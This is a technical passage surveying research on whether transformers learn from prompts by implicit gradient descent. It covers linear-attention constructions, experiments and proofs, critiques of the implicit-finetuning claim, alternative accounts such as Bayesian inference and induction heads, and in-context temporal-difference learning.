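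In a simple case of in-context learning, each prompt contains several pairs of an input x and a label y, followed by a query input without a label. The labels in each prompt come from a different linear rule, so the model can't memorise the rule and has to infer it from the pairs.

### One gradient step as a weighted sum of labels

Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3. The rule is to multiply by 2, so the right answer is 6. An ordinary learning program would look for a weight w that makes wx close to y. For N pairs, the squared loss, averaged over the pairs with a factor of one half, is

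L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient is

∇L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If w starts at zero, the gradient is just −(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. One step of size η then gives

w₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

With η = 0.2, this is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The prediction for the query x_q is

w₁ x_q = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ x_q)

which is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The right-hand side gives the prediction without calculating w₁ first. It adds up the labels, each multiplied by the product of its input and the query. When the inputs are vectors, this product becomes the inner product xᵢ · x_q.

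Attention computes sums of this kind. Suppose each pair occupies one position as a token (x, y), and the query's token is (x_q, 0). If the query and key matrices select the x part and the value matrix selects the y part, the query's score for pair i is xᵢ · x_q and the pair's value is yᵢ. Attention multiplies each score by its value and adds the products. Multiplying this sum by η/N gives exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

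This requires linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. In the example, linear attention uses the scores 3 and 6 directly. A softmax would turn them into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the output would be a weighted average of the two labels, about 3.9.

### One step per layer

The second gradient step depends on the residuals left by the first, yᵢ − w₁xᵢ. The network can't store w₁ in its weights, so von Oswald and colleagues have each layer change the data instead. *Understanding in-context learning in transformers* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024) shows that this works because increasing w by Δw changes the error on a pair (x, y) exactly as much as subtracting Δw·x from y. Each layer therefore subtracts Δw·x, the change in the prediction, from the y part of every token, which leaves the residual there for the next layer to use.

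The query's token goes through the same subtraction. Its target entry starts at 0, so it accumulates the negative of the prediction, and the output stage flips the sign.

| Layers completed | Residual of (1, 2) | Residual of (2, 4) | y part of the query's token | Prediction | Equivalent weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
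| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

Every layer can use the same attention weights. In this example, each layer halves the remaining error, so the prediction approaches 6 and the equivalent weight approaches 2. This weight is implicit in the residuals rather than stored as a number.

The construction also assumes that every example can attend to every other. In a language model, where positions can only attend to earlier ones, the first step could still be correct for the query because it comes last. After that, the residuals of early examples would be wrong, since those examples couldn't attend to later ones.

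### What trained models learned

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, separates what a network can represent from whether training reaches a useful solution. Von Oswald and colleagues addressed the second question by training a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples, each with an input of ten numbers. The training loss was the squared error on the query and did not refer to gradient descent.

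The trained layer reached the same loss as one step of gradient descent with the best step size, and the two made nearly the same predictions. Their weights also matched after the researchers corrected for rescaling that doesn't change the output, such as doubling one matrix and halving another. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that worked just as well. When the inputs were larger than in training, both methods got worse in the same way. The researchers then applied the trained layer up to 50 times in a row, reducing each update by a quarter, and its loss fell along the same curve as the loss from repeated gradient descent.

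The agreement between the weights is the most convincing of these results, because two different algorithms can make similar predictions. But this agreement depended on varied training data. A layer matched gradient descent when it trained on several thousand prompts, but not when it trained repeatedly on the same 128.

Models with more layers did *better* than the same number of plain gradient steps. The researchers traced this to a change that the layers make to the inputs as well as the labels:

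x ← x − γ (Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ) x

They call gradient descent with this extra operation GD++. It helps when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Plain gradient descent needs a step size small enough for the steepest direction, so it makes slow progress in the flattest. The extra operation changes a steepness of λ to λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, for example, steepnesses of 1 and 3 become 0.81 and 1.47, which reduces the ratio between them from 3 to about 1.8.

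A model that applied one layer twice matched GD++ in both its predictions and its weights. For a model with five different layers, the researchers had to fit a step size and a value of γ for each layer. The model's predictions then matched those of GD++ almost perfectly, but averaging its weights with those of GD++ increased the loss. The evidence that deeper models run this algorithm therefore comes mainly from their behaviour.

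Two further experiments relaxed the assumptions. In one, inputs and labels occupied separate tokens, as they would in text. A two-layer model matched only one gradient step instead of two. Its first layer appeared to copy each label to the position of its input, much as the first layer of Brinkmann and colleagues' model gathers both ends of an edge at one position. The model learned this copying only with softmax in the first layer, and training took about ten times as long.

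The other experiment used points on sine waves, which no linear rule can fit. An MLP transformed the inputs, and an attention layer then took a gradient step for a linear model of the transformed inputs. The results were very similar to those from an MLP trained in the usual way so that one gradient step on its output layer would fit a new curve. In the forward pass, the attention layer changes only the equivalent of that output layer, without sending derivatives back through the MLP or adjusting its weights.

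### What researchers have proved about training

Theory explains why training a single layer arrives at gradient descent. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, studied linear regression with noisy labels and inputs that vary equally in all directions. They proved that one layer of linear attention reaches its lowest possible loss by performing one gradient step from zero.

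The best possible answer to the problem comes from ridge regression, which requires inverting a matrix built from the examples. A single layer of linear attention can't do this, so the limits of the architecture explain much of why the best layer takes one gradient step instead. Mahankali and colleagues also proved that the best layer still takes a gradient step for *linear* regression when the labels come from certain nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random weights.

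If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer performs preconditioned gradient descent, which replaces the step size with a matrix A:

w ← w − A ∇L(w)

The matrix A allows larger steps in flat directions and smaller ones in steep directions. In the example with one weight, A is a single number, and A = 0.4 would take w from 0 to 2 in one step. But training fixes A before the model receives the prompt. If the pairs were (2, 4) and (4, 8), the same A would take w to 8, which is further from the correct value of 2 than 0 was. The best A is therefore a compromise across the training prompts.

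Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, calculated this compromise for inputs drawn from a normal distribution. If the prompt has n examples and the inputs have variance λᵢ in direction i, the best step size in that direction is

1 / [ ((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ ]

The best step size approaches 1/λᵢ as the number of examples grows. When there are few examples, the second term makes the steps smaller, which keeps the model from relying too much on a small sample. For ten input directions with a variance of 1 each, the best step size is 0.48 with ten examples and 0.99 with a thousand.

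These results describe the best weights but don't establish whether training finds them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that, for one layer, gradient flow on the attention weights converges to the lowest possible loss.

Much less is certain about deeper models. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues proved that, among weights of a restricted form, the lowest loss comes from taking two gradient steps with a separate step size for each input coordinate. For any number of layers, they proved that weights performing one preconditioned step per layer can bring the gradient of the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. Training could therefore settle on such weights, but other weights may have a lower loss.

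Ahn and colleagues also trained three-layer models, which reached near-zero loss with the preconditioners the theory predicts. In their first experiment, however, they restricted the weights so that every layer had to perform some preconditioned gradient step. That experiment therefore shows which preconditioner training finds, but not that an unrestricted model would learn gradient descent.

Researchers still use linear attention for this kind of theory because they can solve it exactly, as in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026). Many proofs also merge the key and query matrices into one, and *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites work showing that even this small choice can greatly change the course of training.

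### Attention with softmax

Nearly all language models use softmax attention, which fits the original construction less well. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head couldn't match a single gradient step. Two heads came much closer, though the match was still worse than with linear attention. When the attention scores are small, each softmax weight is roughly a constant plus a part proportional to the score, and the second head learned to cancel the constant.

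The difference between softmax and linear attention shrinks in long prompts. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) shows that softmax attention becomes linear when the prompt is infinitely long and its tokens follow a normal distribution, because weighting the inputs by the exponential of their score then shifts their average by an amount proportional to the query. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses the same idea to extend results about training linear attention to softmax attention on long regression prompts. Text doesn't follow a normal distribution, so these results support the mathematical approach more than any claim about language models.

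Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, show that softmax attention performs a different kind of gradient step. They studied classification, where each label is a list with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. One gradient step from zero again gives a sum of labels weighted by xᵢ · x_q, which the model then turns into class probabilities. They replace the inner product with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

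k(xᵢ, x_q) = exp(−‖xᵢ − x_q‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the width σ. It equals an inner product between transformed versions of the inputs, so the weighted sum is still a gradient step, but for a linear model of the transformed inputs. If all inputs have length 1, the kernel is proportional to exp(xᵢ · x_q / σ²), which is what softmax attention computes before it divides by the total. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the division as a step size that adapts to the prompt and shrinks when many examples lie near the query.

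This step size depends on the query as well as the examples, which is unusual for a learning algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent updates a model once, and the same updated model can then be used for any query. One could equally describe the softmax layer as taking a vote among the examples, with those more similar to the query counting for more. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity for a single linear layer, since one gradient descent step from zero is identical to a standard method that averages labels weighted by similarity. They argue that gradient descent becomes the better description when several layers update the residuals in turn.

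In experiments with 100 examples and five classes, the trained softmax layer's loss and confidence closely matched those of the constructed gradient descent step on individual prompts. But in some training runs, the layer attended to the examples *least* like the query and ruled out their labels. Linear attention did worse overall because many moderately similar examples could outweigh a few very close ones. Dragutinović and colleagues also tested the effects of the softmax's kernel width and adaptive step size separately. A kernel with the best width but an ordinary step size was about as accurate as full softmax attention, but less confident. The adaptive step size helped little when the width was wrong.

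A result from May 2026 avoids the ambiguity about voting because the model stores the weights it is learning in a token. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider examples with labels of +1 or −1 and combine each pair into one vector, zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. The last token holds a weight vector θ, which classifies an example correctly if θ · zᵢ is positive. They use the exponential loss

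L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−θ · zᵢ)

Dividing its gradient by the loss itself gives

−∇L(θ) / L(θ) = Σᵢ sᵢ zᵢ, where sᵢ = exp(−θ · zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ · zⱼ)

The weights sᵢ are the softmax of the scores −θ · zᵢ. A single ordinary softmax head can therefore compute this sum and add a multiple of it to θ, which is one step of normalized gradient descent. Examples that θ classifies badly receive the most attention. With two examples whose values of θ · z are 0 and 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. With more layers, θ approaches the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

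Zhang and Cao also proved that training can find such a layer. They trained it to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, but it converged to normalized gradient descent. They take this as a sign that transformers may discover algorithms different from the ones they are trained to imitate. A simpler explanation is that softmax always divides by the total, so the layer was unlikely to match ordinary gradient descent exactly. They then built a deep model by applying the trained layer repeatedly, so the proof doesn't show that a model trained only to predict labels, let alone text, would learn the same algorithm.

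Researchers can also construct transformers that carry out many other procedures. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives one that performs gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) construct one that instead compares the examples with reference functions stored in its weights, then combines the answers of the functions that fit them best.

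Shi and colleagues also trained transformers on quadratic functions with 21 coefficients. When all the training functions came from a hidden two-dimensional family, a transformer given four examples had an average squared error of 0.078 on new functions from that family. Ridge regression, which had to estimate all 21 coefficients from the prompt, had an error of 0.677 and needed 20 examples to do better than the transformer had with four. The transformer had clearly learned something about the family in training. This doesn't rule out gradient descent, since a suitable preconditioner could restrict the steps to the right family.

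### Why researchers call these models mesa-optimizers

Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained models as mesa-optimizers, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for trained networks that themselves carry out optimisation. The objective of this inner optimisation may differ from that of training, the outer optimisation.

Training adjusts the regression models' attention weights to reduce the error on queries across many prompts. Within each prompt, the layers reduce the squared error on the examples. The researchers call this inner process emergent because they trained the models only to predict the query's label and didn't build gradient descent into them.

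Mahankali and colleagues' nonlinear case is a mild example of the two objectives differing. Training rewards accurate predictions of a nonlinear function, but the layer takes a step towards the best linear fit.

Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The regression models hold residuals, but they don't calculate the loss or compare alternative solutions, because the formula for the gradient step is already built into their attention weights. They are mesa-optimizers only in a broad sense, and they optimize a temporary fit to the examples rather than a plan of action.

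Some of the same researchers later used the name for *MesaNet* (2025), whose layers are designed to solve a regression problem on the preceding tokens. The inner optimisation is therefore built into the architecture rather than learned during training.

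## Whether language models learn from prompts by gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues trained their regression models only on prompts full of examples, which directly rewarded learning from a prompt. GPT-3 and similar models acquired this ability while training on ordinary text. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the bolder claim that these language models also learn from examples in the prompt by gradient descent. They call in-context learning "implicit finetuning", as if the examples trained the model a little further before it answered.

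### The shared outer-product form

Their argument starts with an ordinary linear layer that has weights W₀. When gradient descent trains this layer on an input xᵢ, it adds a matrix eᵢxᵢᵀ to the weights. This is an outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The vector eᵢ is an error signal, calculated from the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. After training, the layer's output for a new input x is

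(W₀ + Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ) x = W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The last sum is linear attention, with the new input as the query, the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. One can therefore calculate the output of a trained layer by attending to its training data.

Dai and colleagues apply the same equation in the other direction. If a linear attention head reads examples with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, they add this to its output for a query q:

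Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The matrix in brackets looks like a weight change made by gradient descent, so the paper calls the values "meta-gradients". The derivation leaves out the softmax.

The algebra is correct, but it applies to any linear attention head, even one with random weights, so it doesn't show that the head performs gradient descent. In gradient descent, eᵢ depends on how wrong the layer was, and under squared error an example that the layer already predicts perfectly doesn't change the weights. In attention, vᵢ is a hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix. It can encode an error, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, but it could also encode a word's part of speech. If a head has keys 1 and 2 and values 5 and 7, the "weight change" is 5 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 19, whatever 5 and 7 represent.

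### Comparing a prompt with fine-tuning

Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the values act like gradients. Dai and colleagues gave two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, up to 32 examples of a text classification task in a prompt. They also fine-tuned the same models on the same examples, taking one step per example in the same order and changing only the matrices that produce keys and values. These restrictions guarantee some of the similarities that Dai and colleagues list between prompting and fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples.

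Across six tasks, the prompted 1.3B model correctly answered 86% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected. Prompting was far more accurate overall, which makes this overlap weaker evidence that the two methods work alike. On SST2, a set of film reviews, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while prompting raised it to 92.7%. The prompted model correctly answered 92% of the SST2 questions that fine-tuning had corrected, about the same as the 93% expected on a random selection of questions.

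Dai and colleagues also compared the directions in which prompting and fine-tuning changed the output of each attention layer. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with almost zero for random outputs.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues scaled every output vector to the same length before subtracting the original output. If prompting and fine-tuning both lengthen the vector, scaling shrinks the part that came from the original output, so both differences point partly away from that output. Two unrelated random changes can then score 0.25. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

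Deutch and colleagues then ran the comparison on models with random weights, which can't learn from a prompt. Averaged over five tasks, the corrected similarity for attention outputs was about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. For changes in attention patterns, the trained model scored 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. The attention outputs therefore provide no evidence that the trained model learns by gradient descent, and the attention patterns provide only a little.

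A more basic difference is which layers can influence which. In fine-tuning, the weight change in layer 5 depends on derivatives from layer 6 and above, but when a model reads a prompt, layer 5 can use only what the layers below it have computed. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint layer causality. They cite a construction that would let a large transformer get around it by simulating the forward and backward passes of a much smaller network, but they know of no sign that real models work this way.

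They also tested a form of gradient descent that respects the constraint. It turns each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, as the logit lens does, and trains that layer on the error of its own prediction. Across six tasks, similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention patterns. These scores are still low, and the new method's larger updates may explain some of the improvement. But if language models do something like gradient descent on examples, it is more likely to work within layers than to resemble fine-tuning of the whole network.

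### Why the order of examples matters

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that pretrained language models don't necessarily carry out gradient descent just because a transformer with suitable weights can. They look for differences in behaviour between in-context learning and gradient descent, starting with how the order of the examples affects each.

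Standard gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples before each step, so the order of the examples doesn't affect it or any equivalent method. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight labeled news articles in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably. They varied much less when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the articles instead, even with variants of gradient descent that can depend on order. Order also matters in newer models. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models have higher average accuracy when examples appear in the order of the learning stages than when they are shuffled.

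This is strong evidence against exact equivalence with standard gradient descent, but it is compatible with other versions of the claim. Deutch and colleagues note that one can take a gradient step after each example, as Dai and colleagues did. Even von Oswald and colleagues' construction would depend on order in a language model with several layers, because early examples can't attend to later ones.

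Shen and colleagues also compared the model's ten most likely next tokens after prompting with those after fine-tuning. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. But the lists also overlapped little for most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates and training lengths, so two models that both learned by gradient descent would often fail this test.

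Their argument from the weights is also weak. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require over 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are much less sparse. But the number of zeros depends on the coordinates used to describe the hidden state, and in other coordinates the matrices for the same computation could have none.

### Learning a rule or recognising a task

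*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* studied small regression models that had to infer each rule from the examples alone, although its title can be read as an explanation of how GPT learns from a prompt. GPT has already learned in training that the capital of Germany is Berlin. If a prompt pairs France with Paris and Spain with Madrid, the examples only indicate that GPT should name a capital for Germany, rather than continue with another question or a joke. The regression results don't explain how a model would turn that indication into a loss it could reduce.

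*When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which random labels in the prompt's examples often reduced accuracy only modestly on classification and multiple-choice tasks. Gradient descent on random labels should teach a model the wrong answers, but we would expect a small drop if the examples mainly show what kind of text to classify and which labels to choose from.

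### Other explanations of in-context learning

Some researchers keep the idea of optimisation but propose a faster method. Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes) as well as its gradient. In the earlier example with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the curvature is S = 2.5 and the best weight is 2. One can find this weight by estimating 1/S with a form of Newton's method,

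M ← 2M − SM²

and multiplying M by the average of xy, which is 5. Starting with M = 0.2 gives a weight of 1. Three Newton steps then reduce the error in the weight to 0.5, 0.125 and 0.008. Gradient descent from the same weight, with the same step size as before, reduces it to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

Fu and colleagues (2023) found that successive layers of transformers trained on linear regression match successive steps of Newton's method, while gradient descent would need exponentially more steps to match the same layers. Unlike preconditioned gradient descent, Newton's method computes the curvature from the prompt. This is good evidence that deeper regression models don't use plain gradient descent, but it doesn't show whether language models optimise anything when they process a prompt.

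The Bayesian account, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, treats in-context learning as working out which familiar task the examples come from. The probability of an answer y to a question x is

p(y | x, examples) = Σ over tasks of p(y | x, task) × p(task | examples)

Suppose a model considers two tasks, naming a country's capital and naming its largest city. France–Paris fits both, but Turkey–Ankara fits only the first, so the model should answer "Canberra" for Australia instead of "Sydney", without learning anything new about Australia. Exact Bayesian inference would also ignore the order of the examples if the model assumed that order carried no information, so Shen and colleagues' result is a problem for the simplest version of this account too.

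Other explanations describe parts of the network. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, so if "Aunt Sally" appears in the text, the head can complete a later "Aunt" with "Sally". Other heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a task vector or function vector. When researchers extract this vector from a prompt with examples and add it to the hidden state in a prompt without any, the model often performs the task. According to Rød and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt found that larger language models rely mainly on function-vector heads to learn from a few examples, and that induction heads may be a precursor of these heads during training.

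| Account | What we should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Examples that the model predicts badly change its answer most, and the fit improves gradually across layers |
| Second-order optimisation | The fit improves much faster with depth, even if the loss is far steeper in some directions than others |
| Bayesian inference over tasks | A few examples are enough for familiar tasks, but not for tasks unlike any in training |
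| Induction heads | The model continues patterns that occur in the prompt, and loses this ability without these heads |
| Task vectors | Adding the vector produces the task without any examples |

Several of these accounts can be true at once. A model might use task vectors to carry out something close to Bayesian inference, since Bayesian inference describes what the model computes and task vectors describe how. Some experimental results also fit nearly all of the accounts. Rød and colleagues gave small transformers examples of a linear function followed by examples of a quadratic one. With more linear examples, the transformers predicted the quadratic function less accurately, as we would expect from any method that pools information from the whole prompt.

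Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show that the same architecture can learn different mechanisms. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, each with its own table of probabilities for moving from the current state to the next. A model can either memorise the tables and recognise which one produced a sequence, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

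With few chains in the training data, the models memorised the tables. One circuit combined information from the whole sequence into a task vector, which later layers used to retrieve the right probabilities. With many chains, the models instead learned an induction head that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed. With an intermediate number of chains, a model could learn the general method first and later replace it with memorisation. Gibson and colleagues identified the circuits by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how the predictions changed.

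Each method matches an ideal Bayesian predictor, but the two predictors have different prior information. One has the exact tables used in training, and the other has only the procedure the researchers used to generate them. A Bayesian description of a model's behaviour is therefore not enough to identify the circuit that produces it. In Gibson and colleagues' description, neither circuit calculates errors on earlier predictions. The models are tiny and the task is artificial, but the findings make it less likely that one mechanism explains all in-context learning.

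### Rewriting a prompt as a weight change

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that changing an MLP's weights can have exactly the same effect on its output as adding a prompt. This newer version of the implicit fine-tuning claim doesn't require linear attention or approximation.

Let W be the first weight matrix of the MLP, a the attention output it receives without the prompt, and c the output it receives with the prompt. The required change is

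ΔW = W(c − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The changed matrix gives (W + ΔW)a = Wc, so the rest of the MLP receives the same input as it would with the prompt. For example, if W = (3, 1), a = (1, 0) and c = (1, 2), the original weights give 3 without the prompt and 5 with it. The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), and the new weights (5, 1) produce 5 from a alone. The change is always a single outer product, so it has rank one, and it is the smallest change that works. Networks with residual connections also need a change to the MLP's bias.

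Dherin and colleagues then add the prompt one token at a time, which gives a sequence of weight changes, and show that one can write each change as a step of gradient descent. But this is possible for *any* sequence of changes. If the change is G and the step size is h, one can choose the loss

L(W) = −trace(GᵀW) / h

where the trace adds up the products of matching entries in G and W. Its gradient is −G/h, so one descent step adds exactly G. If a single weight goes from 3 to 5 and the step size is 0.1, the loss is −20w. If the weight had gone from 3 to 1 instead, the loss would be 20w, and this would count as gradient descent too. The loss comes from the change itself, not from the examples, so it can't tell us whether the model got better at the task. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient-descent form follows from algebra alone, and emphasise instead that each gradient measures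 the effect of one more token.

To be evidence of learning, the implicit changes would have to reduce a loss that depends on the examples, such as the squared error on their labels. Dherin and colleagues show this in restricted settings. For linear attention with suitable weights, the total change matches one gradient step on the squared error. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit changes reduced the error on new questions roughly as well as fine-tuning did, and pointed in similar directions to the changes from fine-tuning. This is evidence of something like gradient descent, but again in a model trained specifically for regression.

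The identity holds far more widely, including for networks with random weights, prompts without examples, and recurrent networks whose implicit weight changes never converge as the prompt grows. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the architectures of current language models and tested it on Gemma 3. One test prompt was a request for a Martian weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. With changed weights and no prompt, the model gave nearly the same output probabilities as the original did with the prompt. This prompt contained no examples, so an exact weight change can't by itself be evidence of learning from examples.

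Goldwaser and colleagues also had to run the original model with the prompt before calculating the weights that would reproduce its hidden states, and they note that infinitely many other weight changes would give the same output. They repeated both steps for every new token, whereas ordinary fine-tuning produces one set of weights that works for all later inputs. Dherin and colleagues came closer to fine-tuning by fitting a single weight change to as many as 100 questions at once. The change worked better on new questions when it was fitted to more of them, but they tested it only on linear regression.

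*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) develops a related theory, based on reinforcement learning, for prompts that include scored answers. It assumes that models write better answers after examples with high scores, which is much of what a theory of in-context learning needs to explain.

### Recent tests on language models

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They gave each model the same examples either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then compared its attention outputs as it answered new questions. The outputs were fairly similar in the first and last layers but not in the middle layers, where the researchers expect the model to process the examples as a set.

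The answers differed too. With four examples from SST2, Qwen3-4B reached 85.4% accuracy when prompted and 65.2% when fine-tuned. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.13 when prompted and 0.22 when fine-tuned.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the model to reproduce the attention outputs of its prompted version before fine-tuning it on the labels. Accuracy rose to 90.4% and the gap fell to 0.06. One set of weights can therefore capture much of what a prompt does, and gradient descent can find it if the model is trained to imitate its prompted version. Gradient descent on the labels alone led to different weights and worse answers, which is direct evidence against the idea that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning on the examples. However, they trained until the loss stopped improving, so the experiment is weaker evidence against the idea that prompting resembles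 the first few steps of gradient descent.

Another test is for the error signal that Dai and colleagues' account requires. English speakers can say "gave the child the ball" or "gave the ball to the child", and hearing one form makes them more likely to use it in their next sentence. The effect is stronger when the form is unusual for the verb, and *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports evidence of the same pattern in language models. The pattern is consistent with gradient descent, in which larger errors cause larger updates, but doesn't alone favour it, because more surprising evidence also causes larger changes in belief under Bayesian inference.

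In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied three Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states at the verb after several sentences of one form, then added this average at the verb of a new sentence with no context. From the middle layers on, this made the model favour the same form. The added vector also encoded how strongly the earlier verb usually prefers one form, and reversing that information reversed its influence on the new sentence.

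The vector also contained something like an error signal, a measure of how far the earlier sentences departed from the verb's usual form. But adding the vector did not reproduce the stronger effect of surprising sentences, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use this signal when it continues from the vector. The full prompt may still affect the model through an error signal, since a single vector at one position omits most of what attention can read from the context.

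The claim that a prompt fine-tunes the language model itself therefore has little support. But when a prompt contains a rule that the language model can't recall from training, some layers may still fit a small internal model to the examples by steps like those of gradient descent. None of these studies has found such a process in a pretrained language model. To find one, researchers would have to identify attention values that encode the internal model's errors on the examples and shrink from layer to layer as the fit improves. They would then have to show that changing these values alters the answer as a gradient step would.

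## Learning and planning from experience in the prompt

In-context reinforcement learning means acting better as a record of situations, actions and rewards grows in the prompt, without any change of weights. Such a record gives a model less to learn from than labelled examples with right answers, because it shows what followed each action but not which action would have been best. The task involves both learning and planning, since the model has to use past outcomes to judge where its next action will lead.

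### Passing value backward

The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A value backup updates the estimated value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this from experience. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, it calculates the TD error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

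and adds αδ to V(s). Here γ is the discount on later rewards and α is the step size.

Suppose an agent always moves from A to B to C and then finishes, earning 10 points when it leaves C. With γ = 0.8, the true values are 6.4, 8 and 10. If all estimates start at 0 and each round updates all three states with α = 0.5, the estimates change as follows:

| Rounds completed | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
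| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 4 | 8.75 |

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) proves that layers of linear attention can carry out these rounds. Each move occupies one token, which holds a numerical description of s, a discounted description of s′, and the reward. As in von Oswald and colleagues' regression models, every layer updates the tokens themselves. The reward entry comes to hold the current TD error, and a separate query token tracks the value estimate for the state of interest.

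In the example, each layer would complete one round, so the reward would not affect V(A) until the third layer. Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding model has a similar limit, since it climbs one edge per layer. The limit on value updates is looser if states have overlapping descriptions, because updating one state's value also changes the others. Wang and colleagues also construct a variant, TD(λ), that gives credit to several earlier states in one update.

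Wang and colleagues then trained a three-layer transformer to estimate values on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. The layers shared one set of weights, but training could change every entry. The weights ended up close to those of the construction. Training also used TD learning, but only to make the estimates accurate, not to specify how the layers should compute them. The transformer did not learn TD when the transition probabilities or the state descriptions were the same across tasks. For a single layer, they proved that training stays within a certain family of solutions once it enters, but they did not prove that it enters.

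Later work removes some of the simplifications. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen et al., 2026) constructs a version with softmax attention and proves that its error shrinks with depth if each state attends mainly to earlier visits to itself. With γ = 0.8, over 90% of the state's attention would have to go to those visits, which makes the softmax almost a lookup. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra et al., 2026) runs a single layer of linear attention repeatedly, appending each result to the prompt. Each appended "thought" is a vector of weights rather than words, and it adds one more TD update, so the number of updates no longer depends on the number of layers. The error falls until it reaches a floor set by the amount of experience in the prompt.

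### Why TD updates are not gradient descent

TD learning resembles gradient descent on the squared TD error, ½δ², but it leaves out part of the gradient. After the first round in the example, V(B) is 0 and V(C) is 5, so the move from B to C has a TD error of 0.8 × 5 − 0 = 4. TD learning raises V(B) by 2. Gradient descent would also lower V(C) by 1.6, since that reduces the error too, even though V(C) is already too low. TD learning's updates are called semi-gradient steps because they treat V(s′) as a fixed target, although it is also an estimate. Wang and colleagues show that attention layers can also carry out the full-gradient method, but their trained transformer learned TD.

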